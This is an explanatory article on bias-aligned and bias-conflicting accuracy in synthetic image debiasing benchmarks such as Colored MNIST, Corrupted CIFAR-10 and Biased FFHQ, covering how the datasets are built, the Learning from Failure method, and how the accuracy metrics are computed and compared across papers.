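# Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting accuracy on synthetic debiasing benchmarks

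## What are bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples?

Debiasing benchmarks are labelled datasets, mostly of images, for testing whether a classifier has learned the intended property or a different one that correlates with the labels. Researchers usually plant a known shortcut in the training images, then score the trained classifier separately on bias-aligned test images, where the shortcut gives the right answer, and bias-conflicting ones, where it gives a wrong answer. Well-known benchmarks include Colored MNIST (handwritten digits in ten colours), Corrupted CIFAR-10 (small photographs of objects with effects such as fog or pixelation) and Biased FFHQ (photographs of faces in which age correlates with gender).

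### A digit classifier with two ways to be right

For example, a classifier might be trained to recognise digits from 60,000 handwritten images. Nearly every 0 is red, nearly every 1 is orange, and so on through ten colours. The bias-conflicting share is 1%, meaning that 600 images show a digit in a colour that belongs to another digit.

The digit is the target attribute, the property the classifier is meant to predict. Colour is the bias attribute, which correlates with the label in the training data but does not define it. In *Learning De-biased Representations with Biased Representations*, Bahng, Chun and colleagues (2019) suggest telling the two apart by imagining a change to the attribute and asking whether the label should change too. Changing a red 0 to blue leaves its label as 0, so colour is the bias attribute.

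A classifier can do well on this training set by looking at shape, as its makers intend. It can also ignore shape and read the answer off the colour. A decision rule that predicts the label from the bias attribute is a shortcut. (The word has a somewhat wider meaning in Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, where it covers any rule that works on test data resembling the training data and fails on data that differ systematically.)

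Ordinary training does little to favour shape over colour. Empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which many papers call "vanilla" training, looks for the network parameters θ with the lowest average loss over the n training examples:

$$\hat{\theta} = \arg\min_{\theta} \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(\theta; x_i, y_i)$$

Here ℓ measures how far the network's prediction for image x_i is from its label y_i, and every image counts equally. The colour rule gets 59,400 of the 60,000 images right, so once the network has learned it, only the other 600 still contribute much to the loss, and a large network can memorise those. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) found this problem in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* with Waterbirds, a dataset they made by placing cut-out birds on land or water backgrounds. Their ERM network classified every training image correctly, including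 the 56 waterbirds on land. But it had fitted these exceptions without learning the rule that explains them, and its accuracy on new images was only 60.0% for the worst combination of bird and background.

### The definitions, and a grid to picture them

*Learning from Failure* (Nam, Cha and colleagues, 2020) defines "bias-aligned" and "bias-conflicting" for biased datasets, which meet two conditions. First, some attribute other than the target must nearly determine the label, written as H(y|a_b) ≈ 0. In a dataset of coloured digits, for example, knowing the colour leaves almost no uncertainty about the digit. Second, there must be an unintended decision rule, g_b, based on that attribute. An example is bias-aligned if g_b classifies it correctly and bias-conflicting if g_b does not. If g_b labels every red digit as 0, a red 0 is bias-aligned and a red 7 is bias-conflicting.

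An image is aligned if it follows the dataset's bias rule and conflicting if it breaks it, regardless of how a trained network classifies it. If the rule pairs 0 with red, a red 0 is aligned even when it is so badly written that the network classifies it as a 6. The definition doesn't depend on rarity either. Conflicting examples are rare in the training data, and *Let Samples Sing in Chorus* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes them as belonging to minority groups, but a test set can contain any number of them. The definition needs a small extension when a dataset has more than one shortcut. In Multi-Color MNIST, which gives each digit two background colours, *Bias In, Bias Out?* (2026) counts an image as conflicting if at least one of the colours doesn't match the digit under the rule.

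The examples can be arranged in a grid with ten rows for the digits and ten columns for the colours, ordered so that each digit's own colour falls on the diagonal. The 10 diagonal cells are aligned and the other 90 are conflicting. In the training set above, each diagonal cell holds about 5,940 images and each of the other cells holds six or seven. An unbiased test set has the same number of images in every cell, so a test set of 10,000 images has 100 per cell, with 1,000 aligned and 9,000 conflicting images in total. Bahng and colleagues drew this grid for networks trained on their own coloured digits, showing the accuracy in each cell. The ordinary network was more accurate on the diagonal than off it.

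For a binary task, the grid is two by two. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2021) introduced one such dataset, Biased FFHQ, in *Learning Debiased Representation via Disentangled Feature Augmentation*. Its target attribute is age and its bias attribute is gender. Most of the women in the training set are young (10 to 29) and most of the men are old (40 to 59), so young women and old men are bias-aligned, and old women and young men are bias-conflicting. Half of an unbiased test set is aligned, compared with a tenth for the digits, so a classifier that looked only at gender would still get half the faces right. Lee and colleagues thought this inflated the score, so they tested on the conflicting half alone.

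Sagawa and colleagues use the same grid but treat each cell, one for every pair of label and bias attribute, as a separate group. They report worst-group accuracy, the accuracy in the lowest-scoring cell. The aligned/conflicting split pools the four Waterbirds groups into two pairs, which can hide a difference in accuracy between, for example, waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

### Why an ordinary test misses the shortcut

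The standard way to test a classifier is to split one dataset at random, train on one part and test on the other. The test part then has the same correlations as the training part. If 1% of the examples are bias-conflicting, a classifier that uses only colour scores about 99%.

In a toy example of the problem, Geirhos and colleagues trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but it fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes, because it had learned location. At least three rules fit the original images: classifying by shape, by location, or by the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller). More testing on images with the original layout could not have shown which rule the network had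 learned.

In 2019, Bahng and colleagues trained an ordinary network on digits with coloured backgrounds, where 0.1% of the training images were conflicting. It scored 100% on test images with the same correlation and 10.4% on images with colours assigned independently of the digit, where guessing gets 10%. In a test set of 10,000 images with the training correlation, only about ten would be conflicting, so a network could get all of them wrong and still score 99.9%. Ordinary training has the same weakness in recent experiments. In *BiasEdit*, Seo, Park and colleagues (2026) trained a small network on Colored MNIST with no conflicting examples and measured 99.96% accuracy on aligned test images and 0.56% on conflicting ones.

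On Waterbirds, a high average can hide low accuracy on one group even when the network has learned something about the target. The ERM network that scored 60.0% on its worst group averaged 97.3% on test data distributed like the training data. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, point out that validation data, which researchers use to choose between trained models, often share the correlation too. A model that relies on the shortcut can then score well at every stage until someone deploys it on data without the correlation.

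### Why plant a bias when natural ones exist?

People worry about natural shortcuts. Geirhos and colleagues describe a serious case in which a pneumonia classifier had learned to recognise the hospital an X-ray came from, for instance by a metal token on the scan. But it is hard to measure how well a method works on such a shortcut. Bahng and colleagues explain that a fair test needs either unbiased data or data in which the experimenter controls the bias, and real data rarely offer either. For example, balancing a dataset of frogs in swamps and birds in the sky requires finding or generating images of frogs in the sky.

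Planting the bias avoids this problem. The experimenter knows what the shortcut is, which can be unclear when the bias wasn't planted. In CelebA, a celebrity photo dataset, researchers usually take hair colour as the target attribute and gender as the bias attribute, because the dataset has labels for both. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) looked for the features behind a CelebA classifier's mistakes. They found features that seemed to track hair shape and length or eye make-up, and that overlapped only partly with the gender label. Scoring that classifier by gender alone would therefore measure a proxy for its shortcut.

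When the bias is planted, the experimenter also knows whether each image is aligned or conflicting. Natural photographs don't come with bias labels, so Bahng and colleagues clustered ImageNet images by texture and used the clusters as approximate labels. An ordinary network's accuracy dropped from 90.8% to 88.8% when they gave more weight to rare combinations of texture and class. This small drop is hard to interpret, because the network may barely rely on texture or the clusters may measure texture poorly.

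The experimenter can also set the strength of the correlation, then change it and train again. *How I Met Your Bias* (2025), a study of whether image-generating diffusion models amplify the biases in their training data, relies on this because measuring amplification requires knowing how biased the training data were. The researchers chose this level of bias for the coloured digits, but it is difficult even to estimate for LAION-5B, a huge collection of images from the web.

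Synthetic datasets are less realistic than natural ones. Seo and colleagues defend them as "controlled and interpretable testbeds", but Vitry and colleagues moved their Colored MNIST results to an appendix because they regard the dataset as a toy.

### Learning from Failure

Learning from Failure (LfF), the debiasing method that Nam and colleagues proposed along with their definitions, is a baseline in much of the later work. It needs no labels for the bias attribute. It builds on the observation that when the shortcut is easier to learn than the target, the loss on aligned images quickly falls to near zero, while the loss on conflicting images first rises and falls only later. LfF trains two networks simultaneously. The biased network minimises a generalised cross-entropy loss, (1 − p^q)/q, where p is the probability it gives to the correct label and q is a constant that Nam and colleagues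 set to 0.7. The gradient of this loss equals the gradient of ordinary cross-entropy (CE) times p^q, so an image with p = 0.9 keeps 93% of its influence on training and an image with p = 0.1 keeps 20%. This makes the network rely even more on whatever is easy to learn at the start, here colour. The debiased network trains on ordinary cross-entropy, with each image x weighted by its relative difficulty, W(x) = CE_biased / (CE_biased + CE_debiased), where the two terms are the networks' losses on that image. For example, a red 0 with a loss of 0.01 on the biased network and 0.5 on the debiased network gets a weight of 0.02, so it has little effect on the debiased network's training. A red 7 with a loss of 4 on the biased network and 1 on the debiased network gets a weight of 0.8.

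The weight only estimates which images are conflicting. Li and colleagues note that signals based on loss can confuse the effect of a shortcut with label noise or difficulty. For example, a red 0 mislabelled as a 7 also gives the biased network a large loss. Nam and colleagues also assume that the training set contains some conflicting examples. Other researchers still adopted the idea. Lee and colleagues, for example, kept the weight and added a step that recombines the features of different images to create more varied conflicting examples.

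### Who uses the split

Most people who use these terms are researchers who develop debiasing methods for image classifiers. Related research groups study much the same failure under other names, including "Clever Hans" behaviour, simplicity bias and distributional robustness. Delzer and Bender complain that these groups mainly cite their own members.

Some more recent methods try to describe the shortcut in readable words, remove it, and then check whether the removal worked. In BiasEdit, developed by Seo and colleagues, a vision-language model first tags every training image with keywords. For each class, the method then picks the over-represented keyword that carries the most information about the label. On Colored MNIST, it selected "red" for 0 and "orange" for 1. An image editor changes the colour or the digit to produce conflicting examples, and an ordinary network trains on the original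 and edited images together. Accuracy on conflicting test images rose from 0.56% to 91.28%, while accuracy on aligned ones fell by about three points.

Vitry and colleagues leave the trained network as it is and break its internal activations down into concepts. A person can inspect each concept by looking at the image patches that activate it most. The method then looks for concepts that the network would have to switch on or off to correct its mistakes. Suppressing these concepts raised worst-group accuracy from 45.9% to 63.8% on Waterbirds and from 43.4% to 53.8% on CelebA. On Colored MNIST, the method found the colours fairly easily, but suppressing them didn't help. In one configuration, worst-group accuracy fell from 31.2% to 15.0%, probably because the network's representations of colour and shape were so entangled that removing one damaged the other.

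Researchers can run the same kind of check on a natural shortcut if they make the conflicting examples themselves. Some photographs of skin lesions contain coloured calibration patches, which tend to appear next to benign lesions. *S²COPE* (2026), a method that discovers visual concepts and describes them in words, produced the concept "green circular patch" without any hint that patches mattered. The researchers then inserted a patch into pictures of malignant lesions that the classifier had recognised correctly, and the classifier got 74.9% of them wrong. After they filtered out training images with patches and retrained the classifier's final stage, it got 59.9% wrong.

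## How are the datasets built, and how is the bias-conflicting share set?

Researchers build a shortcut into an ordinary labelled dataset by pairing each class with its own value of a bias attribute. Most images in a class have the paired value, and a few have another. To create this pattern, researchers alter the images (by colouring a digit or blurring a photograph), paste objects onto chosen backgrounds, or select unaltered photographs so that class and bias attribute are correlated. Altering images gives the most control, since any digit can be given any colour. Selection only works if the original collection has enough photographs of the rare combinations.

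### The sampling rule

Nam and colleagues used one rule for both their coloured digits and their corrupted photographs. Let a_t be the target attribute, a_b the bias attribute, and g the one-to-one pairing between them, so that g(0) is red, g(1) is orange and so on. A training image with target value a_t receives bias value a_b with probability

$$p_{\text{train}}(a_b \mid a_t) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{align}} & \text{if } a_b = g(a_t) \\[4pt] \dfrac{p_{\text{conflict}}}{|A_b| - 1} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

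Here |A_b| is the number of bias values, p_conflict is the bias-conflicting share, and p_align is 1 − p_conflict. With ten colours and a share of 5%, a 0 is red with probability 0.95 and takes each of the other nine colours with probability 0.05/9, or about 0.0056. Out of 6,000 zeros, about 5,700 are red and about 33 have each of the other colours. Spreading the rare images evenly keeps them from forming another shortcut. If every off-colour 0 were blue, for example, blue would also help predict that a digit is 0.

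*BiaSwap* (2021), by Eungyeup Kim, Jihyeon Lee and Jaegul Choo, instead draws the colour of each conflicting digit uniformly at random. If that draw includes all ten colours, about one in ten of these digits gets the colour assigned to its class and ends up aligned, so a nominal share of 1% is really about 0.9%. This may have happened in the Colored MNIST that Lee and colleagues released in 2021, since the two papers share authors. Its four training sets contain 249, 491, 986 and 2,449 conflicting images out of 55,000, or 0.45, 0.89, 1.79 and 4.45%, which is about nine tenths of the nominal 0.5, 1, 2 and 5%. The Corrupted CIFAR-10 from the same paper has no such shortfall, with 228 conflicting images out of 45,060 at a nominal 0.5%.

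### Colored MNIST

MNIST has 60,000 training and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits in greyscale. Nam and colleagues picked ten RGB colours at random and kept them for all their experiments. Each colour is the centre of a three-dimensional Gaussian distribution with standard deviation σ. An aligned digit takes a colour sampled from its own distribution, and a conflicting digit takes one from the other nine. Red zeros, for example, therefore vary slightly in shade. Nam and colleagues set σ to 0.05, 0.02, 0.01 or 0.005, and smaller values separate the colours more cleanly. Their main results use the fourth level, apparently the smallest σ, and the example training command on their code page also selects "severity4".

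Nam and colleagues coloured the digit's strokes, and Lee and colleagues followed them in 2021. Bahng and colleagues had coloured the background, which covers most of the pixels. Their version is often called BiasedMNIST, and scores on it are not comparable with those on coloured strokes. With a bias-conflicting share of 1%, ordinary training reached an unbiased accuracy of 88.9% on BiasedMNIST in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, compared with 50.3% on coloured strokes in Nam and colleagues' experiments. The background colouring may not explain all of the difference, because the network used on BiasedMNIST was convolutional and the one used on coloured strokes was a plain multi-layer perceptron.

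Byungju Kim and colleagues, in *Learning Not to Learn* (2019), and Li and Vasconcelos, in *REPAIR* (2019), trained on coloured digits before Nam and colleagues adopted them. Both earlier groups gave their methods the RGB value of each digit as extra information, which LfF does not use.

Arjovsky and colleagues built a different dataset with the same name for *Invariant Risk Minimization* (2019). It has two classes, digits 0 to 4 and digits 5 to 9, and two colours. The researchers first flip a quarter of the labels at random, so a network that classifies the shapes perfectly can score only 75%. They then colour each image to match its noisy label, except for 10% of the images in one training environment, 20% in another and 90% at test. Predicting the label from colour alone therefore gives 80 to 90% accuracy in training but 10% at test. By design, colour is the better predictor during training,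 and the test set reverses its correlation with the label. In the ten-class versions, the shape determines the label, and the test set removes the correlation without reversing it.

### Corrupted CIFAR-10

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small photographs for training and 10,000 for testing, in ten classes such as planes, frogs and trucks. The bias attribute is a type of image corruption from a collection that Hendrycks and Dietterich published in 2019 for testing robustness. Researchers pair each class with one corruption. *SelecMix* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which most dog images have a Gaussian blur.

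At least three versions are in use. Nam and colleagues made two, and Lee and colleagues made another in 2021 by drawing corruptions at random from the available types.

| Version | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Weather and image quality (Nam and colleagues) | snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, spatter, elastic distortion, JPEG compression, pixelation, saturation |
| Noise and blur (Nam and colleagues) | Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle noise; Gaussian, defocus, glass, motion and zoom blur; no corruption |
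| Mixed (Lee and colleagues, 2021) | brightness, contrast, Gaussian noise, frost, elastic distortion, Gaussian blur, defocus blur, impulse noise, saturation, pixelation |

The mixed version uses six corruptions from the weather-and-quality list and four from the noise-and-blur list, all at the highest of five severity levels. In the noise-and-blur version, the bias-aligned images for one class are the uncorrupted photographs.

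The labels for these versions differ between papers. Nam and colleagues use a superscript 1 or 2, while Lee and colleagues call the same two versions "Type 0" and "Type 1". In later papers, "Corrupted CIFAR-10" alone often refers to the mixed version, as in the work of Hwang and colleagues and in *Navigate Beyond Shortcuts* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2024).

Accuracy can depend heavily on which version of the dataset a paper uses. At a bias-conflicting share of 1%, Lee and colleagues reported an unbiased accuracy for LfF of 41.5% on the weather-and-quality version, 42.3% on the noise-and-blur version, and 33.1% on the mixed version. LfF scored more than eight points lower on the mixed version than on either of the others, which is over twice the 3.4 points by which their own method beat LfF on the mixed version.

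### Biased FFHQ

Biased FFHQ is a subset of Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), a collection of face photographs labelled with attributes such as age and gender. It uses two age bands, 10 to 29 and 40 to 59, leaving out people in their thirties, whose class would be hardest to judge. The photographs are unaltered, so the bias comes entirely from which faces the researchers keep. Papers often list this dataset as "real-world". The pictures are real, but the researchers set the strength of the correlation, just as they do for coloured digits.

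Two papers from 2021 describe building the dataset. Kim, Lee and Choo presented it as new in *BiaSwap*, with a bias-conflicting share of 1%. Lee and colleagues also described curating it from FFHQ, with a share of 0.5%. Wang and colleagues credit the second paper, while Hwang and colleagues cite one in their main text and the other in their appendix.

The size of the dataset varies too. Lee and colleagues (2021) used 19,200 training images, 96 of them conflicting, and 1,000 test images. They scored only conflicting test images but did not specify whether the 1,000 includes the aligned half that they left out. *Improving Evaluation of Debiasing in Image Classification* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2022) lists 18,000 training images, 2,000 validation images, and a test set of 1,000 aligned and 1,000 conflicting images. Scores are more precise with more conflicting test images. For an accuracy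 of around 57%, the standard error from sampling alone is about 1.6 points with 1,000 images and 2.2 points with 500.

The two 2021 papers report results for ordinary training that are hard to reconcile, even though both used a ResNet-18. Bias-conflicting accuracy was 51.0% in *BiaSwap* with a bias-conflicting share of 1%, but 56.9% in Lee and colleagues' experiments with a share of only 0.5%. More conflicting examples should raise accuracy, so the images or the training must also differ.

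### Waterbirds, Dogs and Cats, BAR and CelebA

Each Waterbirds image is a bird from one photo collection (Caltech-UCSD Birds) pasted onto a background from another (Places). Since any bird can go on any background, researchers can choose the bias-conflicting share freely. In 2022, Lee and colleagues built versions with shares from 0.5% to 20%.

Dogs and Cats consists of natural photographs, selected so that most dogs have bright fur and most cats have dark fur. The photographs come from a Kaggle dataset with 25,000 training images, according to *Debiasing Classifiers by Amplifying Bias with Latent Diffusion and Large Language Models* (2024). Wang and colleagues used bias-conflicting shares of 1% and 5% and tested only on dark dogs and bright cats.

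Biased Action Recognition (BAR), which Nam and colleagues introduced together with LfF, contains photographs of six actions, each with a typical place, such as climbing on a rock wall or pole vaulting against the sky. Crowd workers answered yes-or-no questions about each picture and drew a box around the place. The 1,941 pictures that showed an action in its typical place became the training set and 654 others became the evaluation set, so the original training set has a nominal bias-conflicting share of zero. LfF needs some conflicting examples to learn from, but Kim, Lee and Choo argue in *BiaSwap* that some of the training pictures are less typical than others.

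CelebA also consists of natural photographs, but researchers don't set its bias-conflicting share. Its 202,599 pictures are labelled with 40 attributes, and researchers choose two that already correlate. Nam and colleagues used gender as the bias attribute and tried two target attributes, the usual hair colour and heavy make-up. The test images are unevenly distributed over the combinations of target and bias attributes, so the team measured accuracy for each combination and averaged the results.

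### From percentages to counts

A bias-conflicting share of 0.5% can mean very different numbers of images in different datasets. Lee and colleagues published the counts for four datasets in 2022. Each entry below gives the number of conflicting images, then aligned ones.

| Training share | Colored MNIST | Biased FFHQ | Waterbirds | BAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 230 / 44,770 | 90 / 17,910 | 24 / 4,771 | – |
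| 1% | 450 / 44,500 | 180 / 17,820 | 48 / 4,747 | 13 / 1,493 |
| 2% | 900 / 44,100 | 360 / 17,640 | 96 / 4,699 | – |
| 5% | 2,250 / 42,750 | 900 / 17,100 | 240 / 4,555 | 76 / 1,493 |
| 20% | 9,000 / 36,000 | 3,600 / 14,400 | 959 / 3,836 | 370 / 1,493 |
| Test set | 8,963 / 1,037 | 1,000 / 1,000 | 4,327 / 4,327 | 280 / 280 |

On Colored MNIST, the 230 conflicting images at a 0.5% share are spread over 90 combinations of digit and colour, so there are two or three per combination and about 23 per digit. Each aligned combination has about 4,477. Biased FFHQ has fewer conflicting images at the same share, but only one conflicting combination per age group (old women and young men), so each has about 45 if the images split evenly.

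The same bias-conflicting share also gives different counts in different versions of a dataset. Nam and colleagues trained on all 60,000 digits, so their 0.5% is about 300 conflicting images. The 2021 version has 249, and the 2022 version has 230 because it reserves 5,000 digits for validation.

The validation sets have very few bias-conflicting images. At a share of 0.5%, Colored MNIST has 30, Biased FFHQ has 10 and Waterbirds has 6. With 10 images, a single image changes the bias-conflicting accuracy by ten points, so this accuracy is a noisy criterion for choosing between trained models.

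The way researchers change the bias-conflicting share varies by dataset. With coloured digits, they can keep every shape and recolour some of them. In Biased FFHQ, the total stays at 18,000, so raising the share means replacing some aligned faces with conflicting ones. In BAR, Lee and colleagues kept the number of aligned pictures fixed and added conflicting ones, so the training set grows from 1,506 pictures at 1% to 1,863 at 20%. The aligned pictures in their training, validation and test sets total 1,941, the size of the original training set, so they probably held out part of that set to get aligned test pictures.

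Researchers also distribute datasets in different forms, some as scripts and some as finished files. Nam and colleagues published a script that generates Colored MNIST, while Hwang and colleagues downloaded the finished files of the 2021 version. People who use the same files train on the same rare images. A script can select different images each time it runs unless it fixes the random seed. With two or three images per combination, one run might include a slanted blue 0 and another might not.

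### Which test sets are really unbiased?

With ten digits and ten colours, exactly one image in ten should be aligned. The 2022 Colored MNIST test set has 1,037 aligned images out of 10,000. Colouring each digit at random would give about 1,000, with a standard deviation of 30, so the images were probably coloured this way. *BiaSwap* describes the same procedure.

Wang and colleagues describe a Colored MNIST test set with equal numbers of aligned and conflicting images, but it was probably the usual one, with a tenth of the images aligned. Ordinary networks get nearly all aligned digits right (99.4% in *BiaSwap* at a bias-conflicting share of 0.5%), so they should score at least about 50% on an evenly split test set. Wang and colleagues' ordinary network scored 32.2% at the same share. They also use the word "unbiased" for their Biased FFHQ, Dogs and Cats, and BAR test sets, which contain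 only conflicting images.

### Where do 0.5, 1, 2 and 5% come from?

Some papers report the percentage of bias-aligned images, and others report the percentage of bias-conflicting images. Nam and colleagues report the aligned percentage, so their "99.5" means a bias-conflicting share of 0.5%. *BiaSwap* and *Bias In, Bias Out?* do the same, and the latter writes it as ρ = 0.995. Lee and colleagues (in both 2021 and 2022), Hwang and colleagues, and Wang and colleagues report the conflicting percentage. The 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues also uses the term "bias severity", which is high when the reported percentage is low.

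The four usual values go back at least to Nam and colleagues in 2020, who used them for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10. Bahng and colleagues had used smaller shares, from 0.1 to 1%. Both 2021 papers copied the four values for their synthetic datasets, and *Bias In, Bias Out?* still used them for Corrupted CIFAR-10 in 2026. Reusing the values makes methods easier to compare, but the definition of a biased dataset doesn't require them.

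In 2022, Lee and colleagues found that none of four earlier methods had been tested with a bias-conflicting share above 5%. They added a 20% setting, arguing that many real datasets are less skewed than the benchmarks. They expected the objection that such a dataset is no longer biased, and answered that an ordinary network still had an accuracy gap, for instance 7.3 points on Colored MNIST.

The objection has some force under the definition by Nam and colleagues, which requires the bias attribute to nearly determine the label, or H(y|a_b) ≈ 0. For ten equally common digits, the uncertainty about the digit is 3.32 bits when the colour is unknown. Under the sampling rule, knowing the colour reduces this to 0.06 bits at a bias-conflicting share of 0.5%, 0.44 bits at 5% and 1.36 bits at 20%. At 20%, the colour is still a strong clue to the digit but no longer nearly determines it.

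## How are the two accuracies computed, and what does a score mean?

To score a classifier, researchers count its correct answers separately on the two kinds of test image. If it gets n_A of the N_A bias-aligned images right and n_C of the N_C bias-conflicting ones, then

$$\text{aligned} = \frac{n_A}{N_A}, \qquad \text{conflicting} = \frac{n_C}{N_C}, \qquad \text{overall} = \frac{n_A + n_C}{N_A + N_C}$$

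Overall accuracy becomes unbiased accuracy when every cell of the grid of target and bias attributes holds the same number of images. Suppose there are C classes, C bias values and m images per cell. The grid has C² cells, of which C are aligned, so N_A = Cm out of a total of C²m images. The aligned images therefore make up 1/C of the test set, and

$$\text{unbiased} = \frac{1}{C}\,\text{aligned} + \left(1 - \frac{1}{C}\right)\text{conflicting}$$

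The aligned accuracy counts for a tenth of the average with ten digits and ten colours, and for half with two classes. *Bias In, Bias Out?* also gives it a weight of a tenth, since it builds its ten-class test sets with an aligned proportion of 0.1.

Rearranging the identity gives the accuracy gap:

$$\text{aligned} - \text{conflicting} = C \times (\text{unbiased} - \text{conflicting})$$

This is useful because many papers print the unbiased and conflicting accuracies but leave out the aligned one.

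### Recovering the missing accuracy

Nam and colleagues measured a conflicting accuracy of 28.15% and an unbiased accuracy of 35.34% for ordinary training on Colored MNIST with a bias-conflicting share of 0.5%. The 7.19-point difference is a tenth of the gap between aligned and conflicting accuracy, so the gap is 71.9 points and the aligned accuracy is 100.05%, or 100% allowing for rounding. The same calculation for their other three shares gives aligned accuracies between 99.7 and 99.9%, as expected from a network that has learned the colours.

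The printed accuracies for LfF are 63.49% conflicting and 63.39% unbiased, so the aligned accuracy must be about 62.5%, which is not in the tables. LfF more than doubled the accuracy on conflicting digits but lost about 37 points on aligned ones. This loss is easy to overlook because it lowers the unbiased accuracy by less than four points.

Such a large loss is believable because *BiaSwap* reports aligned accuracy measured directly on another dataset, Biased FFHQ, where ordinary training scored 98.60% and LfF 59.85%. But LfF doesn't always lose this much. In 2022, Lee and colleagues ran it five times on Colored MNIST at the same nominal share, and their averages imply an aligned accuracy of about 87.6%. On CelebA, with hair colour as the target, the figures from Nam and colleagues imply 88.0% for ordinary training and 87.2% for LfF. A loss of aligned accuracy doesn't by itself show whether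 a network has stopped using the shortcut.

Calculating the aligned accuracy from the other two magnifies rounding errors. The formula is C × unbiased − (C − 1) × conflicting, so if each reported number is off by up to ε, the result can be off by up to (2C − 1)ε. With ten classes, that is about 0.1 points for figures with two decimals, about 1 point for one decimal, and 9.5 points for whole percentages.

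The 2022 Colored MNIST test set has 1,037 aligned images out of 10,000, so aligned accuracy has a weight of 0.1037 in the unbiased accuracy. The ordinary network averages 34.61% unbiased accuracy and 27.04% conflicting accuracy, which implies an aligned accuracy of 100.0%. Using a weight of 0.1 instead would give an impossible 102.7%.

Both printed numbers also have to describe the same trained network. According to *Combating Unknown Bias with Effective Bias-Conflicting Scoring and Gradient Alignment* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), Nam and colleagues reported the best result among all training epochs (passes through the training data). If they picked the best epoch separately for each metric, LfF's aligned accuracy would be at most 62.5% at the epoch with the best conflicting accuracy, and at least 62.5% at the epoch with the best unbiased accuracy.

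Separate epochs might explain an oddity in their results on the weather-and-quality version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. The ordinary network's implied aligned accuracy is 99.0% at a share of 1% but only 84.8% at 0.5%, although the shortcut is more reliable at 0.5%. The conflicting accuracy at 0.5% is 10.5%, close to random guessing, so it may come from an early epoch when the network had learned very little.

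One pair of numbers in the paper's appendix can't be right under any choice of epochs. At the first of the four colour difficulty levels, LfF has an unbiased accuracy of 75.91% and a conflicting accuracy of 68.03%. Because aligned digits count for a tenth of the unbiased average, these figures imply 147% accuracy on aligned digits. Even with perfect aligned accuracy, conflicting accuracy would have to be at least 73.2%. The two figures probably come from different runs or different data, or one is a misprint.

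### What would a guesser score?

Two simple classifiers help in reading these numbers. One uses only the shortcut, and the other guesses at random.

| Classifier | Aligned | Conflicting | Unbiased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut only, ten classes | 100% | 0% | 10% |
| Random guessing, ten classes | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shortcut only, two classes | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Random guessing, two classes | 50% | 50% | 50% |

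Unlike unbiased accuracy, conflicting accuracy can distinguish a network that follows the shortcut from one that has learned nothing. A score well below chance is evidence that the network is following the shortcut, since one that had learned nothing would score about chance. For example, Nam and colleagues tested HEX, a 2019 method for removing texture bias, on the noise-and-blur version of Corrupted CIFAR-10. With 0.5% conflicting images in the training set, HEX scored 4.22% on conflicting test images, where guessing gets 10%.

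With only two classes, a network can have a respectable unbiased accuracy and still fail on conflicting images. In the 2022 experiments by Lee and colleagues, ordinary training on Biased FFHQ at a share of 0.5% reached an unbiased accuracy of 73.5%, compared with 34.6% on Colored MNIST. But accuracy on conflicting faces was 48.8%, slightly below the 50% expected from guessing, while accuracy on conflicting digits was 27.0%, well above the 10% expected from guessing.

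Aligned images can raise unbiased accuracy above conflicting accuracy by up to 50 points with two classes, but by at most 10 points with ten. For this reason, Lee and colleagues reported only conflicting accuracy on the two-class Biased FFHQ in 2021. They kept unbiased accuracy for Colored MNIST and Corrupted CIFAR-10, so their main results table mixes two metrics. When 0.5% of the training images are bias-conflicting, their method scores 65.2% on Colored MNIST and 63.9% on Biased FFHQ. These scores aren't directly comparable, because the first is an unbiased accuracy with a chance level of 10% and the second is a conflicting accuracy with a chance level of 50%.

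The two numbers also differ in how tightly they constrain the unreported accuracy. An unbiased accuracy of 65.2% with ten classes means that the conflicting accuracy is between 61.4% and 72.5%, whatever the accuracy on aligned digits, but a conflicting accuracy of 63.9% with two classes allows any unbiased accuracy from 32% to 82%.

Hwang and colleagues (2022) later copied the combination, as did *Learning Decomposable and Debiased Representations via Attribute-Centric Information Bottlenecks* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2024). A method's average score across the rows of such a table would have no clear meaning.

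Seo and colleagues avoid some of this by reporting the aligned accuracy, the conflicting accuracy and a "group average" for every dataset. If the group average is the plain mean of the other two, it differs from unbiased accuracy whenever there are more than two classes. For their ordinary network on Colored MNIST (99.96% aligned, 0.56% conflicting), the plain mean is 50.3%, but the unbiased accuracy is 10.5%.

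### Measures that combine the two accuracies

The accuracy gap measures how much worse a network does when the shortcut fails. Two other measures come from the 2022 paper by Lee and colleagues. The Align-Conflict score, which they proposed for choosing checkpoints and training settings, is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies:

$$\text{AC} = \frac{2 \times \text{aligned} \times \text{conflicting}}{\text{aligned} + \text{conflicting}}$$

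A harmonic mean is never more than twice the smaller of its two numbers, so high aligned accuracy can't make up for very low conflicting accuracy.

The other measure is an equality-of-opportunity ratio, which they adapted from research on fairness:

$$\text{EO} = \frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B=0, Y=1)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid B=1, Y=1)}$$

Y is the true class, Ŷ the predicted class and B the bias attribute. The ratio compares how often the classifier recognises members of a class when they have one bias value with how often it does when they have the other. In these benchmarks, it is roughly the bias-conflicting accuracy divided by the bias-aligned accuracy. For ordinary training on Colored MNIST with a bias-conflicting share of 0.5%, this gives 0.27, matching the reported ratio.

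The next table shows all three measures for the two simple classifiers and for Nam and colleagues' Colored MNIST results at a share of 0.5%, using the recovered aligned accuracies.

| Classifier | Aligned | Conflicting | Gap (points) | AC score | EO ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 100.0% | 28.2% | 71.9 | 43.9% | 0.28 |
| LfF | 62.5% | 63.5% | −1.0 | 63.0% | 1.02 |
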